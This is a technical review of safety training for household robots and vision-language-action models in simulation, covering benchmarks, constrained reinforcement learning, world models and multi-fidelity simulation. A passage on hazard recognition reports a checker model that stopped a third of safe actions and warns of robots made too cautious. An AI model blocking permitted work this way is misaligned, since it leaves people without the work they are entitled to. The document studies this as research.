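The simulator can treat a folded towel lying on the counter as a rigid block, check whether it is near a burner, and set it on fire once it passes an ignition temperature. The towel's changing shape matters once the robot picks it up, because a loose corner can swing over the flame while the gripper is well clear.

Without cloth physics, a designer can still prevent the fire by assuming the worst. A tea towel of 50 by 70 centimetres, held by one corner, can reach as far as its diagonal:

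$$\sqrt{50^2 + 70^2} \approx 86\ \text{centimetres}.$$

A robot that keeps its gripper at least 86 centimetres from every lit burner can't set the loose end of its towel on fire, but it also can't wipe most of the counter beside the stove. Simulating the cloth would take more computation and prevent the fire no better than this rule, but it would let the robot work closer to the burner, with a margin for the solver's error, which averaged about 4 centimetres with GarmentDynamics.

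### When a rule can replace the physics

A rule can replace the physics when the facts that the simulator tracks are enough to settle whether harm occurs. Let $\phi$ stand for those facts, such as the towel's position and the burner's setting, and let $p(\phi)$ be the probability of harm given them. Any yes-or-no rule based on $\phi$ is then wrong in at least a fraction

$$\min\{p(\phi),\ 1 - p(\phi)\}$$

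of such cases. A towel lying on a lit burner almost always burns, so $p$ is close to 1 and the rule is nearly always right. A pan above its ignition temperature and a tap left running over a full sink are similar.

Suppose the simulator records that the robot has gripped a glass but not how hard, and 30% of such grips end in a slip or a crack. Any rule that uses only this information to label each grip a success or a failure will be wrong at least 30% of the time. The designer could instead give every grip 30% of the penalty for a broken glass, which makes the average penalty correct. But careful and careless grips would then receive the same penalty, so the robot would have no incentive to grip carefully. It could reduce its total penalty only by picking up fewer glasses.

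The physics a simulator needs depends more on what determines a hazard's outcome than on whether that outcome is a yes or a no. Whether a glass breaks depends on force, whether water reaches a power strip depends on how it flows, and whether a carried towel touches a flame depends on the shape of the cloth.

### What IS-Bench's safety checks use

IS-Bench runs in OmniGibson, but its automatic safety checks read object states and positions, so they don't need the flow of a liquid or the shape of a cloth. The checks cover 21 of the 30 safety principles from which Lu and colleagues derived the benchmark's 388 risks. They test, for example, whether the stove is off or an appliance is near the water. For the risk of an overflowing sink, they test whether the robot turned off the tap.

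Only a language model judges the other nine principles, and it checks only whether the robot mentions the risk before starting. Four of them concern liquids or force: drying a wet floor, wiping spills off a wooden counter, leaving room in a pan for boiling liquid, and not pressing too hard on glass or leather. The rest concern storing sharp tools or chemicals, keeping blades away from people, and ventilation. None of the 30 principles depends on the shape of a cloth.

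Lu and colleagues don't sort the 388 risks by the physics they need. Slipping and breakage are among the three least common risk categories. Five of the robot's 18 ready-made skills, including filling and pouring, move liquid simulated as particles, but the safety checks don't depend on where each particle goes.

This count doesn't measure how often real household accidents depend on flow or force, because Lu and colleagues removed risks that were very rare or hard to simulate. Their selection favours hazards that a simple rule can describe.

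The models did poorly within that selection. Lu and colleagues report that the models completed fewer than 40% of tasks safely, although in their detailed results Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.5% with a general safety reminder and 52.5% when it had to list the risks first. With the general reminder, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. It could usually plan around a hazard once someone had pointed it out. When the instructions listed the exact safety conditions, it met 91% of those that applied and completed 67.5% of tasks safely.

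Drawing boxes around the objects in the images also helped, raising the share of risks the models named by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Asking models to think about the risks first made them safer but lowered their task success by an average of 9.4 points. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise more risks.

### When the danger lies in what the object is

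Each scene in HazardArena has a safe and an unsafe version, with the same layout and the same kind of movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one. Modeling the motion in detail doesn't distinguish the two, because they differ in what the objects are.

Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action (VLA) models on safe demonstrations only. These models are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. As the models got better at safe tasks, they also got better at unsafe ones. One of them, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones in simulation. It came close to completing the hazardous action in 61% of the unsafe trials, so many of the apparently safe outcomes were failed attempts.

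The team then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, moves towards the object and returns to its starting position. In simulation, the rate at which π0 completed hazardous tasks fell to 4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. Most of the remaining failures came from paired safe and dangerous tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one.

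The same training worked on a real Franka Panda arm, with 100 trials for each instruction.

| π0 on the real arm | Safe tasks completed | Hazards completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on safe demonstrations only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Trained with refusals as well | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% is two completed hazards in 500 trials. For safety, the team used a soft mannequin as the baby, an unlit cigarette and a power strip without mains power. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can learn to refuse dangerous instructions without any simulation of burns or electric shocks. But the five unsafe tasks matched the kinds of hazard in the simulated suite, so it is less clear how the robot would respond to dangers unlike those in its refusal training.

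### Richer physics or better recognition

The strongest evidence that recognition matters more comes from a test with no simulated physics. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a proposed action, such as watering a plant above a power strip, was risky in the scene shown in a real photograph. The best model was right in 58.4% of cases, while people were right in 85.6% of the sample they judged. Since the models were judging photographs, more realistic simulation of fluids or cloth would not have directly helped them.

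How a robot recognizes a hazard also affects what it does next. Using tasks from IS-Bench, Choi and colleagues gave planning models a description of the danger at the moment of risk. The planners chose the right precaution 90.4% of the time when the description was correct, and 28.4% when it named both the wrong type of risk and the wrong cause.

A model can detect most hazards by calling everything dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83.3% of the harmless cases in the photograph test as risky. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when a separate vision-language model checked the robot's actions. It caught every fire hazard but also stopped a third of the safe actions in that category, and it caught none of the cases where the robot threw away valuables. Hazard rules need closely matched harmless examples as much as dangerous ones, or they will prevent accidents by making the robot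 too cautious.

The argument for richer physics depends on skills these tests leave out, such as handling objects gently. IS-Bench gives the robot a ready-made skill for placing a glass, so the robot can't fail by squeezing too hard. HazardArena moves a real arm, but its unsafe tasks test whether the robot should act at all, not whether it acts gently enough. There is evidence that accuracy helps with handling. In Liu and colleagues' towel-folding experiment, a real arm that already had the towel's target position still did better when it planned with the more accurate cloth solver.

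A developer could compare the two directly by training one robot with low-friction discs and another with simulated water, giving both the same computing time, and testing them on a real wet floor. If the robots avoided puddles equally well but only the second moved the power strip out of the water's path, the developer would know that the fluid simulation was needed for moving the power strip but not for avoiding puddles.

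## Safety training of vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can take so long to run and update that a faster simulator saves little training time. Safety training in simulation still reduced a measure of unsafe events by more than 80% in one set of household tasks, without reducing task success. But most of that improvement came from fewer collisions, and the robot touched dangerous equipment at least as often as before. A network that predicts future images can replace the physics engine during training, but it usually has to be given examples of accidents.

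### Where the time goes

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a VLA model into three parts. A visual encoder processes the camera images, a large language model combines them with the instruction, and a decoder turns the result into robot movements. OpenVLA, a widely used example, has 7 billion parameters. Running a simulator at a million steps per second has little benefit if the policy can't choose actions nearly that fast.

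*Rose* (2026) divides reinforcement learning for these models into three stages: choosing actions, simulating the results and updating the policy. *RoboScope Kit* (2026) times the first two stages in a test of a robot policy on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks. Each run of the policy network took 55 milliseconds, and the simulator was idle during each run. The network ran 25% of the time, which leaves about 75% for simulation, rendering and moving data.

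Training adds the updates. Suppose they take as long as the first two stages together, so that simulation takes 37.5% of the total. If simulation takes a fraction $f$ of the time, a simulator ten times as fast speeds up the whole run by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/10}.$$

With $f = 0.375$, the factor is 1.5, so a 30-hour run would take about 20 hours. Even an infinitely fast simulator would only reduce it to about 19 hours.

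Policy updates can take up a large share of training time even when the policy is much simpler than a vision-language-action model. *ReForge* (2026) trains a policy that chooses the quality of a video stream. Moving the simulator to a GPU cut simulation's share of the training time from 87.4% to 44.5% and raised the updates' share from 9.3% to 43.7%.

A large model doesn't always take most of the time, however. Many VLA models output a chunk of several actions at once, so the network runs less often. In a second benchmark in *RoboScope Kit*, each run of the network supplied 16 steps of movement. Waiting for actions took 4.2% of the time, while rendering took 43.5%. But a robot that carries out the whole chunk can't react to new images until the chunk ends. If a glass starts to tip at the second step, the robot carries on for another 14.

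Detailed simulators can also be slower than the model. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a competition based on the BEHAVIOR household activities, which OmniGibson was built to simulate. Six simulators sharing one GPU ran at a combined 33 steps per second, barely faster than real time. The processor was the bottleneck, even though the policy took half a second to process a batch of ten requests.

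*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports a shorter training time for the larger of two models, contrary to the usual expectation. Training a fairly small policy to navigate simulated homes for 15 million steps took about 50 hours on eight GPUs, or 83 steps per second. Training the larger model, a version of OpenVLA, to reach past a cylinder on a table took 24 hours for the same number of steps, or 174 per second. The larger model probably trained faster because the table scene was much simpler and the model output its actions in chunks. Its training also changed only small add-on layers in the language model, which reduces the computation per update.

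The best remedy therefore depends on the simulator. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) notes that simulators that run physics on the CPU are usually limited by the CPU, while GPU simulators need the same GPUs as the policy. It puts the simulator and the policy on separate GPUs so both can run at once, then uses all the GPUs to update the policy.

### Five hazards in simulated homes

The refusal training in *HazardArena* had VLA models copy demonstrations. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning with a cost limit. In its tasks, called Safety-CHORES, a robot finds objects, picks them up, or does both in homes drawn from a collection of 150,000 computer-generated interiors. AI2-THOR simulates these homes with realistic images, movable objects and a robot arm.

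The robot has two cameras and 20 possible actions, such as driving 20 centimetres forward or moving its arm by 2 centimetres. Its policy starts from SPOC, a model trained to imitate expert behaviour. SPOC's main network has only three encoder layers and three decoder layers, so the experiment doesn't show how the method works on a model with billions of parameters.

The cost covers five kinds of hazard, each partly computed by the simulator and partly defined by a rule.

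| Hazard | What the simulator computes | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | A collision | Little of the floor nearby is reachable |
| Blind spot | A collision | The robot saw the object earlier but can't see it now |
| Fragile collection | Contact, and a change in an object | The object stands in a dense group |
| Critical point | How far an object moves after a small push, and whether the robot later disturbs it | Moving too far counts as unstable |
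| Dangerous equipment | Contact, and a change in an object | The object is on a list of dangerous things |

The critical-point check relies most on simulated physics. The program gives every object a tiny push, for example of 0.2 newtons, runs the physics for a few frames, records which objects move too far, and then puts everything back. A knife balanced on the edge of a table would fail this test, and training penalizes the robot if it disturbs the knife.

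The dangerous-equipment check is mostly rule-based. Zhang and colleagues give lit stovetops as an example, but their published procedure checks only for contact, a change in the object and whether the object is on the list of dangerous equipment. It doesn't check whether the stove is hot, so the robot would learn to avoid cold stoves too. None of the five hazards requires simulating heat, liquids or cloth.

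Every violation receives a penalty of 1, so knocking down a knife counts the same as bumping into a wall. For a hazard that unfolds over several steps, the penalty is applied at the last step, and the algorithm has to determine which earlier movement caused the violation.

### What the safety training changed

Zhang and colleagues used a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight on cost when the robot exceeds its cost limit. They set the limit at 20% of the cost incurred by FLaRe, which trains the same starting policy for task success alone. Training ran for 15 million steps on the two simpler tasks and 25 million on fetching, with 32 copies of the simulator on eight GPUs.

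| Task | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Fetch an object | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The published 83.58% reduction is in the sum of the three costs, so it mostly reflects the fetching task. A second table in the paper lists SafeVLA's fetching cost as 9.0, which would make the reduction slightly smaller.

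On the object-finding task, the safety cost fell below the limit within about a million steps. That would take under four hours at 83 steps per second, the speed Tayal and Nambi's training reached on a similar task. A slow simulator is enough to teach a robot to avoid hazards it meets several times per episode.

SafeVLA's safety training reduced violations involving common hazards, but there is no sign that it helped with dangerous equipment, a rarer one. In a breakdown by type, corners and blind spots accounted for 96% of FLaRe's safety violations, and SafeVLA reduced them from 11.5 per episode to 1.6. Violations involving dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 per episode to 0.065. If the breakdown comes from the 200 test episodes for finding objects, as its totals suggest, that is an increase from 4 violations to 13. These counts are too small to prove that safety training made the robot worse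 around stoves and saws.

A likely reason is that the method adds up the five costs and applies one weight to the total. In the object-finding task, the limit on this total was about 2.3 per episode, and dangerous equipment contributed less than 1% of that amount under FLaRe. The robot could therefore meet the limit by bumping into fewer walls. A separate limit for dangerous equipment would have given the robot some incentive to avoid the rare hazard, although it would still have had few examples to learn from.

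SafeVLA trains on deliberately hazardous scenes without using weights to correct for the extra hazards, which could make a robot over-cautious. The success rates show no sign of this. The test homes came from the same generator as the training homes, but in 81 other types of scene, including shops and hospitals, the policy succeeded in 39% of episodes with an average safety cost of 1.0, compared with 37% and 10.5 for FLaRe. Still, none of the tasks required the robot to work right beside something dangerous, where over-caution would do the most harm.

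To test whether the hazardous scenes were necessary, the team also trained a policy in single rooms without them. Its safety cost was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. But this comparison changes both the hazards and the setting, and a robot trained only in single rooms would probably bump into more doors and walls in a whole home, whatever hazards its training included.

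The team also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot, but only for the picking task. A separate model estimated object positions from the camera images, and the team tuned the simulator to match the robot's movements. They report that the policy avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or collision rates, so the test doesn't show how much safer the policy is on a real robot.

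### One safety label per episode

SafeVLA needs a simulator that reports every unsafe step. Tayal and Nambi's ShieldVLA needs only one label per episode, indicating whether anything unsafe happened.

An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model scores each camera image on questions such as whether the robot is trapped or about to touch something dangerous. A simple statistical fit then adjusts the scores using the episode labels. The result is a safety margin $\ell(o)$ for each image $o$, positive if the scene looks safe and negative if it doesn't.

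From these margins, ShieldVLA trains a safety critic $Q(o, a)$, which estimates how bad things will get after action $a$:

$$Q(o,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(o) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(o),\ \max_{a'} Q(o',a')\right\}.$$

Here $o'$ is the next image, $a'$ is the next action, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. Because of the minimum, a single dangerous moment lowers the value of the steps that lead to it. The network that triggers the recovery policy in *Agile But Safe* works on a similar principle.

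The critic's output, $Q$, determines what the policy learns from each step. If $Q$ is above a small threshold, the policy learns only from the task reward. Otherwise it learns only to raise $Q$. The risk of fire would not affect what a robot learns while wiping the far end of the counter, but if its towel swung towards the burner, it would learn only to move the towel away. A Lagrangian method applies the same weight to the safety penalty in both cases.

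The table compares the two methods on Safety-CHORES. Tayal and Nambi count an episode as a success only if it contains no violation, so the success rates are lower than in SafeVLA's own results.

| Task | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetch | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |

The cost fell by 21% on navigation and 39% on fetching. ShieldVLA reports an average reduction of 57% over five environments, but the costs in its results table fall by an average of about 47%. The largest reduction was on the tabletop reaching task, which has a single obstacle.

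The image scores may have contributed less than the critic. Tayal and Nambi measured how well the scores separate safe frames from unsafe ones using AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe frame scores as more dangerous than a random safe one. On navigation it was 0.548, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The true accuracy is probably higher, because this test counts every frame of an unsafe episode as unsafe, including the harmless ones. But when the team replaced the scores with a plain collision signal from the simulator, ShieldVLA still reached 65% safe success on navigation, and its safe success on fetching rose from 49% to 60%. The safety cost was higher on both tasks.

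Even imperfect image scores could be useful for hazards that the simulator doesn't compute. A vision-language model can recognise a towel hanging over a lit burner without any simulation of heat, as long as the simulator can draw the scene. Scoring images also need not slow training much. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which applies an older vision-language model to safe driving, reports that scoring slowed one method from 14.5 to 12.6 steps per second. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports 20–22% more training time when the model scores every step and 6.5% when it scores every fourth. These overheads are small partly because the simulators were slow. With a simulator running at a thousand steps per second, the same model would take up most of the training time.

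Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the critic can learn only from situations the robot enters, which is a problem when unsafe events are very rare. They tested ShieldVLA only in simulation.

### Training inside a predicted video

A learned world model is a network that predicts what the cameras will see next from the current images and the robot's actions. It can replace a physics engine during training. In principle, it could learn from recordings how a towel swings, without a cloth solver. But the network is large, so simulation becomes another heavy GPU workload.

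*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a version of OpenVLA in this way to handle objects without hitting obstacles. Its world model is an adapted video generator that predicts eight steps at a time and then continues from its own prediction, so errors can build up. One small network estimates from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding. Another uses the planned actions and the world model's internal summary of the scene to estimate the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step.

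For each instruction and starting image, the policy makes 16 imagined attempts. The algorithm reinforces attempts that do better than the group's average and weights reward against cost with a Lagrange multiplier. The cost of an attempt is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps,

$$c = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j,$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$ are the highest probabilities in the attempt. The limit on the average cost is 0.2. Because the formula ignores the many safe steps, a long quiet stretch can't hide a dangerous one. But a single step of certain contact adds only 1/16, or about 0.06, so three such steps still fit under the limit. For a glass that breaks at the first touch, the highest probability would be a better cost than an average over 16 steps.

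The test measured safe success, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a collision. With obstacles near the target object, as in training, *SafeDojo* scored 8.25 percentage points higher than the best of six other methods, which included SafeVLA. With obstacles further away but in the robot's path, it scored about the same as the best method trained in an ordinary simulator. On a real Franka arm, it had the highest average safe success over five tasks.

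*SafeDojo* still depends on an ordinary physics simulator for examples of collisions. For each group of four tasks, its world model learned from 1,500 simulated episodes, half of which contained a collision. The real robot supplied 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe data.

### Recognising danger and choosing a safe action

To keep a robot safe, a world model must both recognise a dangerous situation and predict which of several similar movements will avoid the accident. Bolla (2026) measured these two abilities separately in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*.

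At each decision, a VLA model generated a half-second movement. A program tested it in an exact copy of the simulator and checked for violations such as pushing another object by more than 5 millimetres or pressing with more than 200 newtons. If it found any, it tested 15 other movements from the model and chose the one with the fewest violations. If none was safe, it could also lift the arm or move it away. With a model called π0.5 on one set of longer tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

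Bolla then tested whether learned models could replace the exact simulator. He trained critics on the 16 candidate movements from each of 46,202 decisions. The critics that saw the candidates detected dangerous situations well, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86. A critic that saw only the situation did just as well, so the score mostly measured how dangerous the situation was. When the critics ranked candidates within the same situation, their AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

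Models that predict the future did no better. One of them, Cosmos Policy, predicted the final positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 millimetres, while assuming that the objects never moved gave an error of 5.8 millimetres. A predicted video can look convincing but miss a small movement that determines whether a glass falls.

Even with the exact simulator, an error of about 3 millimetres in the positions of objects removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. On the longer tasks, the program chose a safe movement less often with a 10% error in friction than with a 9-millimetre error in position.

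However, fine ranking may not always be necessary. For π0.5, choosing only between the proposed movement and the two simple escape movements achieved most of the improvement in safety. Speed is a more immediate obstacle, because the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second, and the search took 5 to 8 seconds on Bolla's computer when the proposed movement looked unsafe.

Bolla's experiment used world models to filter actions during operation, while *SafeDojo* uses one for training. But *SafeDojo* also compares attempts from the same starting point, so it needs some ability to rank them. Its better results may come from its longer attempts, which differ more from one another, and from its training data, in which half the episodes contain a collision.

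### Can ordinary data teach a model about rare accidents?

A world model trained only on ordinary robot recordings is unlikely to predict rare accidents reliably. If a towel fire happens in 1 of 100,000 episodes, a random set of 1,500 episodes has about a 1.5% chance of containing one. Collecting 750 fires, the number of collisions in each of *SafeDojo*'s training sets, would take 75 million episodes.

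Larger collections don't solve the problem. Li and colleagues' survey describes a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 robot types. At the same fire rate, it would contain about ten fires, and the real number is probably lower because people who record demonstrations try to do the task well. A network that always predicted "no fire" would be right 99.999% of the time on such data, so ordinary training would barely penalize it for missing the fires.

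A video generator's general training videos may include burning towels, which could help it generate a plausible fire. But it would still have to predict which movements of the robot's arm would set a particular towel on fire at a given distance from the burner.

Decisions where the choice of movement matters are also scarce in ordinary data. Only 1,641 of Bolla's 46,202 training decisions, or 3.6%, included both safe and unsafe candidates. Retraining the critics with more of these decisions improved their ranking slightly, but giving the existing ones more weight made no measurable difference. A designer would therefore probably need many different fires and near misses, rather than thousands of repetitions of the same ten fires.

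A physics simulator can produce examples of accidents without real damage, and *SafeDojo* used one to generate its collisions. A world model trained on these examples also learns the simulator's errors. If towels can't burn in the simulator, the world model will probably predict that putting one on a lit burner is safe.

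## Combining cheap and costly simulation

A robot can learn most of a task in a fast simulator and finish in a detailed one, or train in a single simulator that switches on detailed physics only for the objects that need it. An algorithm can also run a few episodes in both simulators and many more in the fast one to reduce the influence of chance. In published experiments, switching detailed physics on and off made simulation up to three times as fast, and combining episodes from two simulators matched the results of using 16 times as much data from the detailed one. These methods help least with hazards that the fast simulator leaves out.

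### Starting cheap and finishing detailed

Suppose a robot practises clearing tables for 500 million steps in a fast simulator with magical grasp, then for 1 million steps in OmniGibson. At 24 steps per second, the second stage takes about 12 hours. The robot has already learned to get around the kitchen, so it can use those hours to learn how hard to squeeze a glass.

Khairy and Balaprakash (2022), in *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, point out that such a head start is reasonable only if the cheap simulator's estimates of how good each action is lie close to the true values. Some earlier methods assume that the best achievable values $Q^*$ differ by no more than a small known amount $\beta$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$:

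$$\left|Q^*_{\text{cheap}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{detailed}}(s,a)\right| \le \beta.$$

One rare hazard can break this assumption. If the robot loses 10,000 points for a fire and towels can't burn in the fast simulator, the two values for putting a towel on a lit burner differ by about 10,000, even if the simulators agree almost everywhere else. A $\beta$ large enough to cover this action is too large to be useful for the others.

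The robot can also carry over bad habits from the first stage. With magical grasp, it could pick up the glass without centring its fingers on it. If the fast simulator penalised it for approaching any pan, it may also avoid the stove in the second stage, and so never learn that cold pans are harmless. The second stage therefore has to start with a policy that still varies its actions.

The robot can also forget what it learned in the first stage. If a towel catches fire in 1 of 100,000 episodes of 500 steps, a fast simulator with a simple fire rule produces about ten fires in the first stage, but the second stage has only a 2% chance of including one. The robot could then lose its caution around the stove, unless the developer starts some of the detailed episodes with a towel near a lit burner.

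A short final stage of training on a real robot may improve a policy only a little. In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that picked up a cube almost every time in simulation but only 40.0% of the time on a real Franka arm. After 80 updates with four real episodes each, ordinary training reached 55.0% on the real arm, while a method that kept using simulated episodes alongside the real ones reached 91.7%. The policies' success in simulation fell during real training, which is consistent with adapting to the real arm but also shows that a later stage can undo behaviour that worked in an earlier one. If that behaviour was avoiding a rare hazard, the loss might go unnoticed.

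### Letting an algorithm choose the simulator

Instead of fixing the stages in advance, Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, let an algorithm choose a simulator before each round of training. It starts with recorded data from the true environment and trains three policies, each on a different random half. It also keeps an estimate of how likely each policy is to be the best of the three. For each simulator $k$, it then calculates

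$$\frac{I_k}{\lambda_k},$$

where $I_k$ is how much new data from that simulator should reduce the uncertainty about which policy is best, and $\lambda_k$ is the price of running it. The algorithm picks the simulator with the highest ratio. If that ratio is below a threshold, it uses the most accurate simulator.

Sifaou and Simeone tested this on HalfCheetah, a simple simulated two-legged runner, with three versions that used less of the simulation budget but made gravity 1.25, 2 and 2.75 times too strong. With the same budget, the algorithm earned more reward than training on only the least accurate or only the most accurate version. It also beat a fixed schedule that split the budget equally and moved from the least to the most accurate version, though the schedule came close when the budget was large.

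The algorithm would probably undervalue a simulator that can model a rare fire, because it estimates each simulator's information gain from that simulator's earlier data. If those data contain no fires, the ability to simulate one adds nothing to the estimate. The method's theoretical guarantee also assumes that extra low-fidelity data never make the result worse, which is false if the robot learns from them that a towel is safe on a burner.

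### Detailed physics only where it matters

A simulator can also mix levels of detail within one scene. In their truck-unloading simulation, Tallavajhula and colleagues computed full physics only for parcels near the robot. Parcels further away stayed still, though other parcels could bump into them. When the robot couldn't reach any parcels, the program stopped checking the distant ones for contact. It computed full physics for the suction plungers on the arm only while the robot was picking something up.

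The program simplified a parcel's physics only after the parcel had lain still outside the robot's area for two simulation steps. It also returned every parcel to full physics at regular intervals, so any stack that should have collapsed could do so before the robot's next decision.

The simulation ran up to three times as fast as with full physics everywhere. In two of the three test loads, the robot's unloading rate was within 10% of the rate with full physics. The shortcut mainly missed how force passes through a tightly packed pile, which can shift parcels at the back when the robot pushes on the front.

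The extra speed also led to better decisions. After five hours of planning, the mixed-detail plan unloaded parcels about 1.5 times as fast as the full-physics plan when both were tested with full physics. A program that learned to choose between picking and sweeping reached 68% test accuracy after one hour with mixed detail. With full physics, it reached 59% after one hour and 70% after two.

In the kitchen, a program could simulate the towel as cloth only while the robot holds it near a lit burner, and treat it as a rigid block the rest of the time. If the towel needs cloth physics in a fraction $f$ of steps, the average step in OmniGibson's smaller home takes

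$$41.7f + 17.2(1-f)\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

With $f = 5\%$, this is 18.4 milliseconds, or 54 SPS instead of 24. The calculation assumes that the simulator can switch cloth on and off during an episode without delay. If the designer makes lit burners more common in training and $f$ rises to 50%, the speed drops to 34 SPS.

Distance from the robot would be a poor way to decide which objects need detailed heat simulation, because a pan can overheat while the robot is in another room. More generally, the designer has to know which objects can cause an accident before deciding which ones to simplify.

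### Correcting a few detailed episodes with many cheap ones

Suppose a robot knocks over 14 glasses in 100 episodes in a detailed simulator. Those kitchens may have been unusually difficult, with more glasses near the edge of the counter. Running the same 100 kitchens in a fast simulator helps check this. If the robot knocks over 12 glasses there, but averages 10 per 100 episodes over a huge number of fast simulations, the sample was probably harder than usual. Subtracting the two extra glasses gives an estimate of 12 per 100 for the detailed simulator. The fast simulator's result used in this correction is called a control variate.

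Let $W_i$ be the cost of episode $i$ in the detailed simulator and $Z_i$ its cost in the cheap one. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_Z$, and $\mu_Z$ is the average cheap cost. The corrected estimate from $n$ episodes is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[W_i + \alpha\,(Z_i - \mu_Z)\right].$$

In the glass example, $\alpha = -1$. Since $Z_i - \mu_Z$ is zero on average, the estimate is correct on average for any fixed $\alpha$, even if the cheap simulator is very inaccurate. For independent episodes, its variance is

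$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_W^2 + 2\alpha\,\text{Cov}(W,Z) + \alpha^2\sigma_Z^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the best value, $\alpha^* = -\text{Cov}(W,Z)/\sigma_Z^2$. The correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}(W,Z)}{\sigma_W\,\sigma_Z}$$

lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely the two costs vary together. Substituting $\alpha^*$ into the variance gives

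$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_W^2 - \frac{\text{Cov}(W,Z)^2}{\sigma_Z^2}\right] = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_W^2}{n}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the variance falls to $1 - 0.81 = 19\%$ of its original value, so 100 detailed episodes give as precise an estimate as about 526 would without the correction. With $\rho = 0$, the fast episodes do not reduce the variance.

The factor $1-\rho^2$ assumes that the program knows the cheap average exactly. If it estimates the average from $m$ cheap episodes, including the $n$ paired ones, the variance is

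$$\sigma_W^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{m}\right].$$

With ten cheap episodes for every detailed one and $\rho = 0.9$, the variance falls to 27% instead of 19%.

Fast episodes also take computing time. If a detailed episode takes 50 times as long as a fast one and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, the best mix is about 15 fast episodes per detailed one. The variance is then about 32% of what detailed episodes alone would give in the same computing time. If $\rho$ is below about 0.28, it's better to run only detailed episodes.

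### Training with two simulators

The same correction can reduce noise in training. A policy-gradient algorithm uses the rewards in each episode to work out how to adjust the policy, and with few episodes the adjustments are noisy. In the version used by Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, an episode with $T$ steps contributes the gradient of

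$$X = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the reward from step $t$ onwards and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken. The team corrected $X$ in the same way as $W$ above. To make the paired episodes similar, they started both in the same state and used the same random numbers to choose actions. The episodes still drift apart when the physics differs, which lowers the correlation.

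The tests used three simple simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The low-fidelity environment had normal gravity and friction, and the target environment had one of the two multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 5. Both environments ran on the MuJoCo physics engine, so the low-fidelity one was only assumed to need less computation. Each update used 100 steps from the target environment and up to 100 times as many from the low-fidelity one.

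For Hopper with altered gravity and Walker2d with altered friction, the method beat training on target data alone in all eight cases where gravity or friction was between 0.5 and 2 times normal. With five times normal gravity, Hopper's correlation and the method's gain both fell almost to zero. For HalfCheetah, low-fidelity data tended to be harmful, but the method did about as well as training on target data alone when the change was mild or moderate. The method was also less stable with five times normal friction, possibly because the estimate of $\alpha$ was noisy.

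In another test, the low-fidelity environment rewarded Hopper for the opposite of the real task. A policy trained only in that environment learned to end the episode as quickly as possible. The combined method still did much better than training on target data alone, because results from the two environments are also informative when they reliably move in opposite directions.

The team left out a fourth robot, Ant, because its observations and rewards depend on contact forces that they couldn't reliably reset. Training a robot to hold a wet glass might pose the same problem, since the outcome depends on the forces at the fingertips. Starting both episodes before the robot grasps the glass would avoid this, but it would give the two simulations more time to diverge.

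The 2026 paper adapted the method to PPO and tested it on a humanoid and a four-legged robot in Isaac Lab, on flat and rough ground. The simplified simulator used simpler collision shapes, longer physics steps and fewer rounds of correction, and it ignored collisions between parts of the same robot. The method beat PPO trained only on data from the detailed simulator in 14 of 16 comparisons and was never clearly worse. For the humanoid on rough ground, with the smallest amounts of detailed data, it matched PPO trained on 16 times as much detailed data. This comparison leaves out the computing time for 4,096 copies of the simplified simulator. When policies from the simplified simulator transferred easily, methods that learned directly from its data did even better.

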